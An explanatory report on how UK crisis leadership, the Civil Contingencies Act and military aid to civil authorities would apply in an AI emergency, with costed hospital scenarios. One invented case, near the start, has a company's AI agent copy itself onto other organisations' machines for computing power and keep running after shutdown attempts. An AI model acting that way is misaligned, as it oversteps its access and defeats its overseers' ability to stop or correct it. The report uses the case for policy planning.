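# UK military aid to civil authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre in an AI emergency

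## Who leads when Britain faces an emergency

In the United Kingdom, civilian ministers lead the response to emergencies. The armed forces help when a government department or other civil authority asks for it, which is officially called military aid to the civil authorities (MACA). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has much of the state's expertise on cyber attacks. A serious emergency involving computers can therefore involve a civilian department, an intelligence agency and the military at once, with a different minister responsible for each.

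The same arrangements must cover floods, strikes, pandemics and terrorist attacks. It is much less clear whether they would help or hinder in an AI emergency. An AI emergency is a serious, fast-moving threat to life, essential services or national security in which an AI system is the cause or the main instrument.

Two invented cases give an idea of the range:

- A hostile state sends AI agents into the networks of English hospitals. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using digital tools, with little human direction.) The agents lock staff out of patient records faster than defenders can restore access.
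- A British company sets an agent to manage its servers. The agent copies itself onto other organisations' machines to get more computing power and keeps running after the company tries to shut it down. Bank payments start to fail as a side effect. Nobody has attacked anyone.

The runaway agent is an example of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and nobody can readily stop or correct it. The House of Lords Library has briefed peers on how this could happen in theory. Westminster Brief reproduced a January 2026 exchange in which a peer told the Lords that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of autonomous AI systems that might escape human control.

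### Three kinds of leadership

Political, technical and military leadership are separate in a British emergency. A minister takes political responsibility, deciding on the government's behalf and answering to Parliament for the result. The technical lead is the body that works out what is happening and advises how to stop it. The armed forces keep military command, the authority to give orders to service personnel, even when those personnel are working for a civilian department.

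In the hospital case, the Health Secretary would normally be politically responsible and the NCSC would lead the technical work. If soldiers drove ambulances, they would take orders from their own officers.

Four bodies matter most for what follows:

- GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. It answers to the Foreign Secretary.
- The NCSC, open since 2016, is the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber security and leads the technical response to serious cyber incidents. Civil departments remain answerable for the consequences of those incidents.
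- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Its research covers abilities that could help an AI system evade human control, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records.
- The Ministry of Defence runs the armed forces. It supports other departments in most civil emergencies and leads in a few, such as disruption to the defence sector itself.

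### What the Civil Contingencies Act requires and permits

The main statute is the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, is reviewing the Act. Its call for views, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), summarises how the Act works.

Section 1 of the Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment somewhere in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Only the harms listed in the Act count as damage to human welfare. They include loss of life, injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

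The human welfare part of the definition applies whatever caused the damage, so both hypothetical cases would probably qualify. The security part covers only war and terrorism, so a runaway AI system that copied defence secrets but disrupted nothing might fall outside the Act.

Part 1 of the Act places duties on local organisations. Category 1 responders, such as the emergency services, councils and NHS bodies, must assess risks and plan for emergencies. Category 2 responders, such as utilities and transport operators, have the lighter duty of cooperating and sharing information. In England and Wales, both meet in Local Resilience Forums, partnerships that have no legal identity and cannot give their members orders.

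Part 2 permits something much more drastic. In the gravest emergencies the government can make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament has examined them. Three conditions, the "triple lock", apply:

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- The measure is necessary and urgent for preventing, controlling or mitigating some aspect of it.
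- The regulations are appropriate and proportionate.

Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as possible. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones under the same rules.

No government has used Part 2. Ministers have preferred laws for particular sectors, such as energy and water, which Parliament has already scrutinised and which the people subject to them already know. AI probably has no equivalent. In the March 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan cited no emergency power over AI systems or their developers, and said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. Part 2 might therefore matter more in an AI emergency than in any emergency so far.

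The Act contains little about central government. Councils and ambulance services have statutory planning duties, but central government's arrangements rest on convention, guidance and ministers' accountability to Parliament.

### From local responders to COBR

*The Amber Book* (2025), which the UK government rewrote in April 2025, is its framework for managing crises from the centre. Decision-making has three levels and follows the principle of subsidiarity, which means that people at the lowest suitable level make the decisions and higher levels step in only when lower ones need them.

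- Local responders deal with most emergencies by themselves. This is the right level when the consequences are local and touch few sectors, or touch several only lightly.
- A lead government department coordinates the national response when one sector suffers severely or several are affected, and local responders can't cope without help from the centre. The lead department is the one answerable for planning for, and responding to, that kind of emergency. Usually it is the department that already makes policy in the area.
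- COBR comes in for the most serious cases. The name stands for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, and it refers to the meetings at which ministers and officials coordinate the response. The triggers include consequences across the whole country, damage that spreads from one sector to another, and demands beyond what the lead department can coordinate. Another trigger is an event so unusual that existing plans don't fit it.

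These thresholds are indicative, and an emergency can skip levels. The Amber Book gives the example of evidence that a hostile state is interfering in a general election, which could go straight to the centre. The attack on hospitals would probably reach COBR within hours. The runaway agent might reach it simply because it was new, provided someone recognised early enough that the failing payments and the strange server traffic had a common cause.

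Either the lead department or the Cabinet Office can conclude that COBR is necessary. The Cabinet Office then advises Number 10, and the Prime Minister decides whether to convene it. Officials normally meet before ministers do. The ministerial meeting is formally a Cabinet committee, so its decisions bind the whole government. COBR has no fixed membership. Specialists from operational bodies can attend and brief ministers directly, so a technical lead such as the NCSC can take part without being responsible for the decisions.

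### How the Cabinet Office and the lead department divide the work

Once COBR is running, the Cabinet Office supplies the secretariat, maintains a shared picture of events, brokers solutions and settles disputes between departments. The lead department continues to lead on the cause of the crisis and its main impact. Other departments handle the effects on their own sectors, and public bodies act within the responsibilities their parent departments have delegated to them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own response in devolved matters such as health, while the UK government leads on matters it has kept, such as energy supply in Great Britain.

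The Lead Minister usually chairs COBR and takes overall charge of the response. The Prime Minister can take the role or give it to another minister, often the Secretary of State of the lead department. A senior official, the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner, advises the Lead Minister and coordinates the departments. If it isn't obvious who that official should be, the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, does the job until someone is appointed.

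The Cabinet Office itself leads the response to the very largest emergencies, called "whole-of-system" crises, which have catastrophic effects that cascade through society over a long period. It shares the advance planning for them with the department responsible for the risk.

An important provision for AI emergencies covers cases where no department is the obvious lead, or where the main consequence changes so quickly that the original lead no longer fits. The Cabinet Office then advises Number 10 on which department should lead, and coordinates the response until one is chosen.

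This scheme leaves two problems unresolved. Under the Amber Book, the lead department's Secretary of State and the Lead Minister both answer to Parliament for the collective response. This is harmless when one person holds both posts, but if the Prime Minister or a Cabinet Office minister takes over as Lead Minister, two people are accountable for the same thing. The second problem is that the lead department is supposed to lead on the cause of the crisis, but in a cyber attack the people who understand the cause are likely to be in the NCSC and answer to the Foreign Secretary, so the department would be directing work that it largely cannot judge for itself.

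### Cyber attacks and AI in the list of lead departments

The government's published list of who leads on what, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), covers 46 numbered types of emergency. In December 2025, the Cabinet Office web page that carries the list, *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), still offered the version dated 18 August 2023.

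Cyber attack is not one of the 46. It appears in the heading of a group of 13 entries about disruption to critical sectors, as one possible cause alongside major software failure, malicious attack and supply chain disruption. The lead therefore depends on what stops working, as these entries from the UK government list show:

| What is disrupted | Who leads the response |
|---|---|
| Health and social care in England | Department of Health and Social Care |
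| Financial services | Treasury |
| Electricity, gas and fuel in Great Britain | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
| Telecommunications | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Air and sea transport | Department for Transport, jointly with the Home Office if the cause is malicious |
| Space-based services | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, jointly with the Ministry of Defence if the cause is malicious |
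| Armed forces and defence sector | Ministry of Defence |
| Government services with no other lead | The Cabinet Office supports the response |

Artificial intelligence is not among the 46 entries. The government left out a small number of risks on national security grounds, so it may have named a lead for AI without publishing it.

Parts of the list are also out of date. It assigns telecommunications and space to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband in 2026, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported. A successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, was being formed. The peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, a very long time in AI.

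The list's omission of AI probably matters little for the attack on hospitals. The Department of Health and Social Care leads because health services are failing, and it makes little difference to that allocation whether the intruders are people or AI agents. The runaway agent is harder to assign. The Treasury would lead on the failing payments, and "major software failure" is broad enough to cover them. But no department on the list is assigned to lead on the agent itself, which is spreading across machines in many sectors. If someone caught it before any service had failed, there would be no disruption by which to pick a lead.

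The Cabinet Office can step in and choose an interim lead when an emergency begins, but lead departments do most of their work in advance. They have to spot risks early, write down a reasonable worst case, try to prevent it, and draw up and rehearse plans. An interim lead chosen after the crisis has begun can't have done this preparation.

MPs have tried to find out who leads on AI. In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified risk assessment, would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis made no commitment and said that the government kept all the register's risks under review (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March Narayan answered a more direct question, about what mechanisms coordinate preparation for loss of control across government. He described AISI's research and a programme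 providing up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow their developers' goals, but named no coordinating mechanism or lead department. This research may well reduce the risk, but it does not establish whom a hospital or a bank should call. The new register came out in July 2026, and the new entries that the government highlighted in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) concern the criminal justice system and the gas network.

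### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The UK government's Resilience Action Plan, published in July 2025, changed little about who leads in an emergency. Ministers kept the lead department model, with the Cabinet Office in a central but supporting role. In a Lords debate that month, a peer objected that responsibilities had multiplied until nobody took charge in a crisis (Parallel Parliament, *Government Resilience Action Plan Debate*, 2025). The Amber Book had made a firmer change a few months earlier. In its *Module 1 Implementation Update UKG UK COVID 19 Inquiry Response*, the government told the Covid-19 inquiry that the book had codified the Cabinet Office's leadership in whole-of-system emergencies.

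A year later, in July 2026, the Cabinet Office reported on progress in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The lead department model was still in place, but since 2025 a single COBR Directorate within the Cabinet Office had combined the teams for long-term resilience and immediate crises. The report also described a Home Defence Programme, which aims to align military and civilian effort during international hostilities that affect the UK. Departments are updating their "War Books", the central protocols for a conflict, and a national exercise is due in 2027. This planning could help if a hostile state were behind an AI emergency, but it has no obvious relevance to a runaway agent.

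The Cabinet Office also promised clearer guidance for lead departments. The government first planned to publish it by the end of 2025, but the 79-page *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) did not come out until 26 November 2026. It is meant to set a common baseline for national resilience.

Larger changes would have to come through the review of the 2004 Act, which is due to report in March 2027. In its call for views, open from July to October 2026, the Cabinet Office asked whether the definition of an emergency and the triple lock were still right, whether the Act should cover more operators of critical infrastructure, and what had resulted from leaving central government's own arrangements out of statute. Putting those arrangements into law would take an Act of Parliament. The Cabinet Office made clear that it thinks the present model works, but was open to opposing views.

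In a June 2026 debate on Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister argued for the model, telling MPs that the department with the expertise, contacts and legal powers in a sector should be in charge there, and that a single department owns each risk. This argument is persuasive for floods or fuel but weaker for a hazard that crosses sectors. Doubts about the model are not new. In evidence that UK Parliament published in July 2026, a witness who claimed to have devised the National Security Council, the ministerial committee on security, said the lead department's shortcomings in decision-making were one reason for creating it.

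In *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found existing plans largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time, when several might strike together or set each other off. It thought leadership was missing. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), a summary of its recommendations, the committee called for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer at the top grade of the civil service. That minister would be the obvious person to take political responsibility for an unassigned risk like AI. GCHQ or another specialist body would still lead on technical matters, and the armed forces would keep military command.

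## How a civil authority asks for military help

The armed forces have no general duty to respond to a civil emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act places no responsibility on the Ministry of Defence, as the government noted in its policy paper on military aid, *2015 to 2020 government policy* (2016). A request for help normally needs the agreement of a minister in the department that wants it and a minister in the Ministry of Defence.

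The rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *UK Operations*, better known as Joint Doctrine Publication 02. The fourth edition dates from November 2021. No fifth edition has appeared publicly, although the government's *Joint Doctrine* web page has announced new editions of other manuals. The doctrine therefore predates today's AI agents, and some departments it names have since changed their names. NHS England's *Guidance for the NHS in England on requesting military aid* applies the same rules to hospitals.

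Requests are fairly common. The Ministry of Defence supported 63 in 2019, 303 in 2020, 319 in 2021 and 98 in 2022, according to *Military Aid*, an answer to a parliamentary question by the defence minister James Heappey (2023). The Home Office made 33 of the 2019 requests, more than all other departments combined, according to a companion answer with the same title (Heappey, 2023). Statewatch's *UK deployment of armed forces in support of civilian authorities* cites a House of Commons briefing's higher figure of 550 for 2020, which probably includes requests that did not proceed.

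### From the liaison officer to the defence minister

A request can start at either end of government. In a top-down request, a department or COBR asks for troops. In a bottom-up request, a local body such as a council, police force or hospital asks, and its lead department in Whitehall decides whether to back it. For a hospital trust in England, the steps are roughly these:

1. The trust speaks to its joint regional liaison officer, a senior officer who works full time with the civilian responders in a region and is on call day and night. There are 18 of these officers, all from the Army, plus four liaison officers from the Royal Navy and nine from the Royal Air Force (RAF).
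2. The trust involves NHS England's regional emergency team and fills in the request form. Its finance director, or another executive with authority over money, signs before the formal submission, because the trust normally pays.
3. NHS England's national resilience team reviews the request. If several trusts are asking at once, a panel of senior finance, workforce and legal staff, with someone from the Ministry of Defence, sorts them by need.
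4. Standing Joint Command (UK), the military headquarters in Aldershot that coordinates the armed forces' support to civil authorities in the UK, checks the policy, the law and the money. It produces a rough costing, which NHS finance staff endorse.
5. Officials in both departments write advice for their ministers. The Health Secretary endorses the request, and the Minister for the Armed Forces approves or refuses it.
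6. If the answer is yes, the Ministry of Defence issues an activation order. This tells the services to find the people and usually places them under Standing Joint Command.

NHS England is inconsistent about the order of the later steps. In the opening of its guidance, a health minister authorises the request before the Ministry of Defence receives it, but in its flowchart the military costs the request before the minister authorises it. The flowchart's order makes more sense because the minister needs to know the cost before agreeing to pay it, but a procedure for emergencies should make the order clear.

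Councils and Local Resilience Forums ask for military help through the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments must ask the Ministry of Defence through the Scotland Office, Wales Office or Northern Ireland Office.

On the form, the trust states the effect it wants and leaves the choice of people and equipment to the military. The Ministry of Defence suggests verbs that its planners will recognise, such as clear, deliver, evacuate, guard, search and transport. During the 2014 Thames Valley floods, for example, police helicopters could supply only low-level pictures. Local responders told the RAF liaison officer that they needed a wider view and helped pick the areas to cover, and the RAF sent Sentinel and Tornado aircraft.

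The form also covers where, when and for how long help is needed, what else the authority has tried, and what will happen without military help. The authority accepts the cost of the help and takes responsibility for its own risk assessment. It may also have to indemnify the Ministry of Defence against any claims arising from the work. The liaison officer then adds the likely units, timings and hazards.

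When the form reaches Whitehall, officials consider policy, political direction, the law, precedent and whether the forces have the people to spare. Ministers are more likely to approve a job if the forces have done a similar one before, which puts the first authority to ask for something new at a disadvantage.

### Shortcuts through the process

NHS England sets no deadline for any of these steps, though it says the process can move at speed when necessary. Several shortcuts exist.

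The most drastic form of military aid is immediate assistance. A standing order made on 17 January 1983 by the Defence Council, the body at the top of the military chain of command, lets a local commander act at once in a disaster without asking ministers or even superior officers. The commander must judge that the work is urgently necessary to save life, relieve distress or protect property. The local commander is the most senior person on the spot, even if that person is a private soldier.

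The threat must be imminent, by which the Ministry of Defence means there is no time to consult the chain of command or plan in detail. The troops may do only what the disaster requires, and the commander must report what is happening as soon as practicable.

In larger emergencies, a minister can ask for troops at a ministerial COBR meeting. If a defence minister is there to accept, the department needs no separate ministerial request, but it must still put the request in writing and agree to pay the costs.

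A department can get routine liaison and military advice without a minister's approval. After a formal request, a senior officer in the Ministry of Defence can send a military assessment team to advise on what the forces could do. The team may conclude that there is nothing for the forces to do, but the authority pays nothing for the assessment either way. Meanwhile, the trust can send a draft of its form to Standing Joint Command so that military staff can begin work before the civilian approvals are complete. In very large emergencies, ministers may let military commanders approve particular tasks, as they did in the Covid-19 pandemic.

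Military help is of little use if the civil authority asks for it too late. After the floods of 2013–14, residents complained that troops had arrived only in mid-February, weeks into the flooding. Forces News' *Operation Temperer* recounts that the Defence Secretary, Philip Hammond, blamed councils for being slow to accept offers of help.

### The principles that govern approval

For every request, there must be a definite need and a clear task, and the authority must have ruled out commercial firms, the voluntary sector and mutual aid from similar organisations.

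One of two further conditions must hold. The first is that the authority lacks the capability, and making it build one would be unreasonable or far too expensive. The second is that the authority has some capability, but not enough or not soon enough, and the job is too urgent to wait.

The rule about alternatives still allows military help when private firms can do part of a job but cannot finish all of it in time. After Storms Desmond and Eva in the winter of 2015–16, Cumbria County Council could hire firms to survey and clear its roads. The Ministry of Defence still sent engineers, because there were more damaged roads, some of them remote, than the region's firms could handle.

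The rule also protects business and the defence budget. Service personnel must not compete with commercial firms or serve as a cheap substitute for them. The ministry does not usually keep people or equipment specifically for civil emergencies. It uses spare capacity to help, although according to the doctrine, military aid increasingly comes at the expense of other defence work.

Defence ministers can temporarily waive the principles in exceptional circumstances, such as a catastrophic or potentially catastrophic event. They can also step in earlier than the principles indicate if waiting would let the situation worsen and require more troops later. Both would matter a great deal in an emergency that developed faster than people could react.

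Ministers and doctrine differ on how reluctant the forces should be to help. In *Military Aid*, Heappey (2022) called military support a last resort, but reported that the Ministry of Defence had approved 19 of the 21 requests it received between 1 August and 16 November 2022. The doctrine, published a year earlier, had dropped the "last resort" description. The approval rate fits the doctrine better, but it may overstate the forces' willingness to help, since liaison officers presumably talk authorities out of weak requests before they are counted.

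### The law behind a deployment

A request that satisfies the principles still needs a legal basis. There are three:

- The Royal Prerogative, meaning the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without a statute, covers military work that complements what civil authorities do. Police, border and customs requests usually fall here.
- A Defence Council Order under the Emergency Powers Act 1964 lets service personnel do urgent civilian work of national importance, where they replace something that civil authorities would ordinarily provide. A minister must authorise it, and two members of the Defence Council should sign it on the same day. The 1983 order is a permanent example.
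- Emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act are the remaining possibility.

The choice between the prerogative and an order depends on whether the task is "normal military work". The phrase has no legal definition, so officials rely on experience and precedent. They ask whether the military has trained people for the role, whether those people do it as their day job, and whether it is traditionally a military activity.

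The doctrine's flowchart defines military work more loosely, as anything that draws on training the forces already have for military purposes. On a broad reading this would cover almost everything, because soldiers train to drive, cook and carry stretchers. Whether the forces complement civilians or replace them probably decides more cases. A bomb disposal team complements the police, but a soldier who drives an ambulance is standing in for a paramedic or driver, and needs an order.

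The legal basis gives troops no special authority over the public. They have only an ordinary citizen's powers of arrest, and they carry weapons only if the order sending them expressly allows it.

### Who pays

Treasury rules require departments to charge for services outside their funded tasks, and Parliament does not normally fund the Ministry of Defence to help hospitals. There are three charging levels.

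The Ministry of Defence charges full cost by default. This covers direct and indirect spending, including the basic pay that personnel would have earned anyway. Full cost usually applies to planned support, repeated requests for the same help and recovery work after the immediate danger has passed. When troops prepared to cover for striking health workers in 2014–15, for instance, the ministry charged full cost because it had planned the operation in advance.

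Marginal cost covers only the extra spending that the task causes, such as travel, food, fuel and cancelled contracts. It generally applies while responders are still dealing with the emergency and the request comes from a strategic coordinating group, the temporary body that brings local responders together. NHS England defines marginal cost more narrowly, as accommodation and subsistence, so a trust that budgets on that definition could fail to allow for fuel.

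The Ministry of Defence can waive its charges when there is an imminent threat to life, a need to relieve distress or a need to protect significant property. It also does not charge for liaison officers or assessment teams. Where NHS England refers to a cost waiver, central government pays through the Department of Health and Social Care.

The rate the Ministry of Defence charges for its help can change during an operation. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, it charged marginal cost for helping the police investigation and full cost for cleaning up contaminated sites, and the two jobs sometimes overlapped. Ministers can reduce or waive charges in the national interest.

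### Who commands the troops

Because service personnel stay under military command, the civil authority decides what it needs and the military decides how to provide it. A strategic coordinating group can ask a military commander to move people from one hospital to another, but it can't order it. It can't give orders to the ambulance service or the council either.

For most work on land, command runs from the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces, to the Standing Joint Commander, and then to a regional joint military commander, who normally heads an Army brigade or regional headquarters. Naval and air operations have their own commanders. The ministry can also keep scarce specialists under a separate command.

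At the scene, military officers work alongside the civilian responders and take part in their joint assessment of risk, but they must still make their own judgement about danger to their people. If they disagree with the civilian commander about that danger, they report the disagreement up the military chain of command.

### What the doctrine offers against cyber attacks

The doctrine's chapter on capabilities covers cyber defence in one short paragraph. Requests for cyber help will typically reach the Ministry of Defence through the NCSC, under an existing memorandum of understanding. The doctrine's example of such help is a Defence Digital Rapid Response Team, from the ministry's IT organisation. A headquarters at Corsham in Wiltshire coordinates any call-up of cyber reservists. The doctrine also lists cyber among eight kinds of specialist support, and notes that the ministry's civilian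 staff have cyber skills too, though they deploy only as volunteers.

The government's page on *Headquarters Standing Joint Command (UK)* lists six types of support, from severe weather to chemical and nuclear threats, but does not list cyber. The closest entry is reducing the effects of disruption to national infrastructure or systems, and its example is fuel deliveries.

A request for cyber specialists therefore takes a different route from a request for soldiers to move patients, because the NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, screens it. The NCSC can judge whether a military team would add anything, and it can compare one victim's needs with another's in a way that a health minister can't. But the doctrine does not give the memorandum's terms, so it is unclear whether a minister approves each team, who pays, or whether the authority must rule out commercial firms first.

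There is no known public record of a request for military cyber specialists. The closest digital example is a form from the pandemic, *Request for Military Aid to the Civil Authorities* (2023), in which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) asked for military support for its Counter-Disinformation Cell. The campaign group Big Brother Watch has put the form online. It shows that the ordinary form can be used to request help with computer-based work, although this work had little to do with repairing a network.

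Counter-drone teams are a better precedent for lending technical specialists. An RAF unit, 2 Counter-Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Wing, fulfilled 13 military aid requests between 2022 and early September 2025. In *Unmanned Air Systems*, his answer to an MP, the defence minister Al Carns (2025) withheld some details because the requests involved nationally significant events and other discreet tasks.

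A cyber request could be missing from the public record for similar reasons. The Ministry of Defence has given MPs regular lists of military aid since November 2020, but these might not include teams that deploy under the NCSC memorandum. The public record therefore can't show that no such request has been made.

The known victims of serious attacks turned to bodies other than the military. Ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays, disabled Redcar and Cleveland council in 2020, and GCHQ staff came to work beside the council's IT team, according to the council's leader, Mary Lanigan (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *Oral evidence*, 2023). At the same hearing, John Ward of Ireland's health service said it hired a specialist firm and several professional services companies after an attack in 2021. When the Department for Work and Pensions took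 some services offline in November 2026, it said the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates responses to incidents affecting government organisations, were helping it (Martin, *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'*, 2026).

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) now pays for a commercial cyber incident response service, arranged in advance, that English councils can use only in severe incidents (*Supporting councils with a cyber incident response service*, 2025). The firm that provides it meets the NCSC's higher standard. MHCLG decides which incidents are severe, partly from the council's report to the NCSC.

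### An illustration: 50 people for a disabled hospital

In a single-trust version of the earlier hospital case, an AI agent has left staff at an English trust without patient records, test results or telephones. The trust asks for 10 cyber specialists to find and remove the agent and help restore the systems, and 40 general staff to carry notes, blood samples and messages between wards. It wants both groups for 14 days. The prices are invented too, but the rules are real.

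The request for 40 general staff meets the principles fairly easily. Their task is clear, and the need is obvious once the telephones stop working. The trust would have to show that neighbouring hospitals, staffing agencies and volunteers can't supply enough people in time. It already has porters and clerks, so it would rely on the condition that it has some capability but not enough. It should avoid asking for military doctors and nurses. Many of them already work in the NHS, so calling them up could take staff away from another hospital, and NHS England expects to support such requests only exceptionally.

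The 10 specialists are harder to justify. "Remove the agent" describes an effect, but in the first hours nobody may know how far the agent has spread or which machines are safe to touch. An assessment team could help turn that effect into a task that Standing Joint Command could approve. The trust would also have to explain why it couldn't hire an incident response firm. On capability, the trust would struggle to argue that it can't reasonably be expected to have any cyber defence. It would do better to say that an unusually fast attacker has overwhelmed its IT team.

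The legal basis also differs, because carrying notes and samples is ordinary hospital work, so the 40 need a Defence Council Order. The Defence Council must accept that the work is urgent and of national importance, which is plausible for a major trauma centre but less certain for a small trust whose neighbours can take its patients. In the first hours, the 1983 order could cover soldiers from a nearby barracks if patients' lives were at risk, but work on later days needs a separate order.

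The Royal Prerogative is the better choice for the specialists while they are hunting an intruder, because defending networks is what they are trained for and do every day in the military. Rebuilding the hospital's appointment system is closer to standing in for the trust's IT staff. A legal adviser might therefore put the restoration work under the same Defence Council Order as the portering, so that the specialists don't have to interrupt a repair to decide which kind of work it is.

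Neither the doctrine nor the NHS guidance includes daily rates, so the bill rests on assumptions:

- Pay and overheads come to £450 a day for a specialist and £250 a day for a general staff member.
- Accommodation and subsistence cost £120 per person per day.
- Travel and fuel cost £6,000 in total, half on the way in and half on the way out.
- Everyone stays for all 14 days, and there is no VAT, contingency charge or bill for cancelled military work.

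The specialists provide 140 person-days and the general staff 560, which makes 700. Pay and overheads are (140 × £450) + (560 × £250) = £203,000. Accommodation and subsistence are 700 × £120 = £84,000.

| Charging level | What the trust pays for | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | Pay and overheads, accommodation and subsistence, travel and fuel | £293,000 |
| Marginal cost, Ministry of Defence definition | Accommodation and subsistence, travel and fuel | £90,000 |
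| Marginal cost, NHS England definition | Accommodation and subsistence | £84,000 |
| Zero cost | Nothing | £0 |

In practice the level of charge would probably change. If the first two days were free because lives were in danger, the next eight were at marginal cost and the last four at full cost, the trust would pay £133,000: £48,000 for the middle period, £82,000 for the final one and £3,000 for the journey home. If the ministry decided that a commercial alternative to the specialists existed, it would also have to charge VAT on their services, which at 20% would add £16,200 to the full-cost bill.

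These sums are small compared with the damage. The attack on Redcar council cost it £11.3 million, by Lanigan's account, and the government contributed £3.68 million. She recalled that a minister first promised to meet the cost, whatever it was, and that officials then questioned the council's figures. The military aid form would settle who pays before anyone arrives, though the requesting organisation generally has to pay.

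Two weeks might be too short as well. Ireland's health service got the key to its locked data within about a week but took four months to restore 99% of its systems. Redcar took eight and a half months. Reservists can volunteer for UK emergencies for up to 14 days, with their employers' support. After that, the forces must rotate volunteers or formally mobilise people, so a team of reservists could reach its limit on the day the trust's request expired, with most systems still down.

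Command would split the same way as the request. A regional joint military commander would run the 40 general staff. The specialists might answer to a separate military headquarters and take technical advice from the NCSC. The trust would still own the network and would have to decide which systems to switch off, because a wrong decision could harm patients.

### Rules that fit a digital emergency badly

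The most awkward requirement is that commercial options must be ruled out first. This makes sense in an ordinary cyber attack, because private firms do much of this work and may know hospital software better than a military team does. It does not work when an AI agent attacks hundreds of organisations on the same day, because each victim would have to call the same firms and wait for their answers before it could say that none could help. Officials in Cumbria could count the damaged roads and the available contractors, but a single hospital has no similar way to count the country's available cyber responders, many of whom can work remotely for clients anywhere.

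The NCSC is better placed to judge when that supply has run out, and one judgement could cover every victim. Defence ministers can already waive the test under the doctrine, so this needs no new law. But someone would have to propose a waiver while the attack still looked manageable, and officials might reasonably hesitate to commit scarce military teams that early.

Mutual aid has a similar weakness. A flood in one county leaves the next county's fire engines available, but hospitals that share software may fail together, and those still running will not want to lend their IT staff. Cyber reservists may be busy defending their civilian employers. The Ministry of Defence helps mostly out of spare capacity, and if it has to protect its own networks too, it could have few specialists to send when civilian need is greatest.

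The 1983 order is also hard to apply to a cyber emergency. It suits a platoon that comes across a burst riverbank, because the local commander is there and can see what needs doing. A cyber team in Corsham may be the nearest qualified help for a hospital in Newcastle, but it is doubtful whether its leader is a "local commander" there, and the doctrine does not cover remote work. This gap matters more when an agent spreads in minutes, because such a threat leaves no time to consult anyone, yet acting on a live hospital network without consulting the hospital could be dangerous.

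Requests must be in writing, which is difficult if an authority's systems have all failed. Redcar lost its telephones, email, computers and printers at once. A liaison officer with a laptop could get round this for one hospital, but the 18 joint regional officers would struggle if 50 hospitals, as well as banks and councils, were in the same position.

Preparation could remove some of these problems. The Army's standby battalions already practise putting up flood barriers with the Environment Agency, but the doctrine's chapter on capabilities describes nothing equivalent for hospital networks. Bomb disposal goes further and has a standing arrangement. Outside London, a police force that finds a suspicious device calls a joint operations centre at Didcot directly, and the centre sends the nearest suitable team without a new decision by ministers. A similar arrangement for cyber teams would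 need agreement on access to patient data, liability for mistakes and who may order a system offline. The memorandum between the NCSC and the Ministry of Defence may already settle some of this, but the public record does not show which parts.

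## Military aid in the Covid-19 pandemic and in strikes

The largest test of military aid so far was Operation Rescript, the armed forces' support to the Covid-19 response within the UK. When the operation ended, Heappey (2022) told an MP in *Defence COVID-19 and UK Resilience Assistance Summary* that about 34,000 service personnel had deployed on more than 450 tasks over two years.

The 34,000 never all served at once. In March 2020 the Ministry of Defence put 20,000 people on standby, but only about 4,000 were at work on most days, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Manpower or mindset* (2021). By late May the ministry had cut the standby force to 7,500. The ministry later explained that most of the people at higher readiness never had to deploy because the public had kept to the lockdown and other departments had kept essential services running.

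Plans made before the pandemic gave the forces a much smaller role. In its 2011 flu strategy, the government warned local planners that troops would fall ill too and might have little or no help to spare. Nobody asked the military for anything in Winter Willow, a 2007 flu exercise. Both details come from *Witness Statement of David Peter Williams CB* (Williams, 2023), the evidence that the ministry's most senior civil servant gave to the Covid-19 inquiry. His colleague Wyatt (2025) added in *Witness Statement of Paul Wyatt* that the ministry's pandemic plans did not cover testing or contact tracing, because the national strategy didn't either. Both statements are the ministry's own account, not findings of the inquiry.

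### Faster approval and better requests

Early in the pandemic the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, let officials and commanders approve requests at the lowest practicable level, provided the requests were not novel or contentious. The House of Commons Defence Committee called this effectively a blanket approval. By 1 June 2020 the armed forces had carried out 163 tasks.

Many of the people asking for military help did not know how to request it. Williams said the Department of Health and Social Care had made fewer than a dozen requests between 2015 and 2020, and Wallace told MPs that some departments had never seen a request before. The Ministry of Defence responded by sending out more liaison officers, and Scotland alone had 55.

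Liaison officers helped hospitals and councils describe their needs in terms military planners could use, and warned the ministry about requests before the forms arrived. Staff in the Defence Medical Services told Wyatt that this also let them compare different organisations' needs instead of giving in to whoever asked most persistently.

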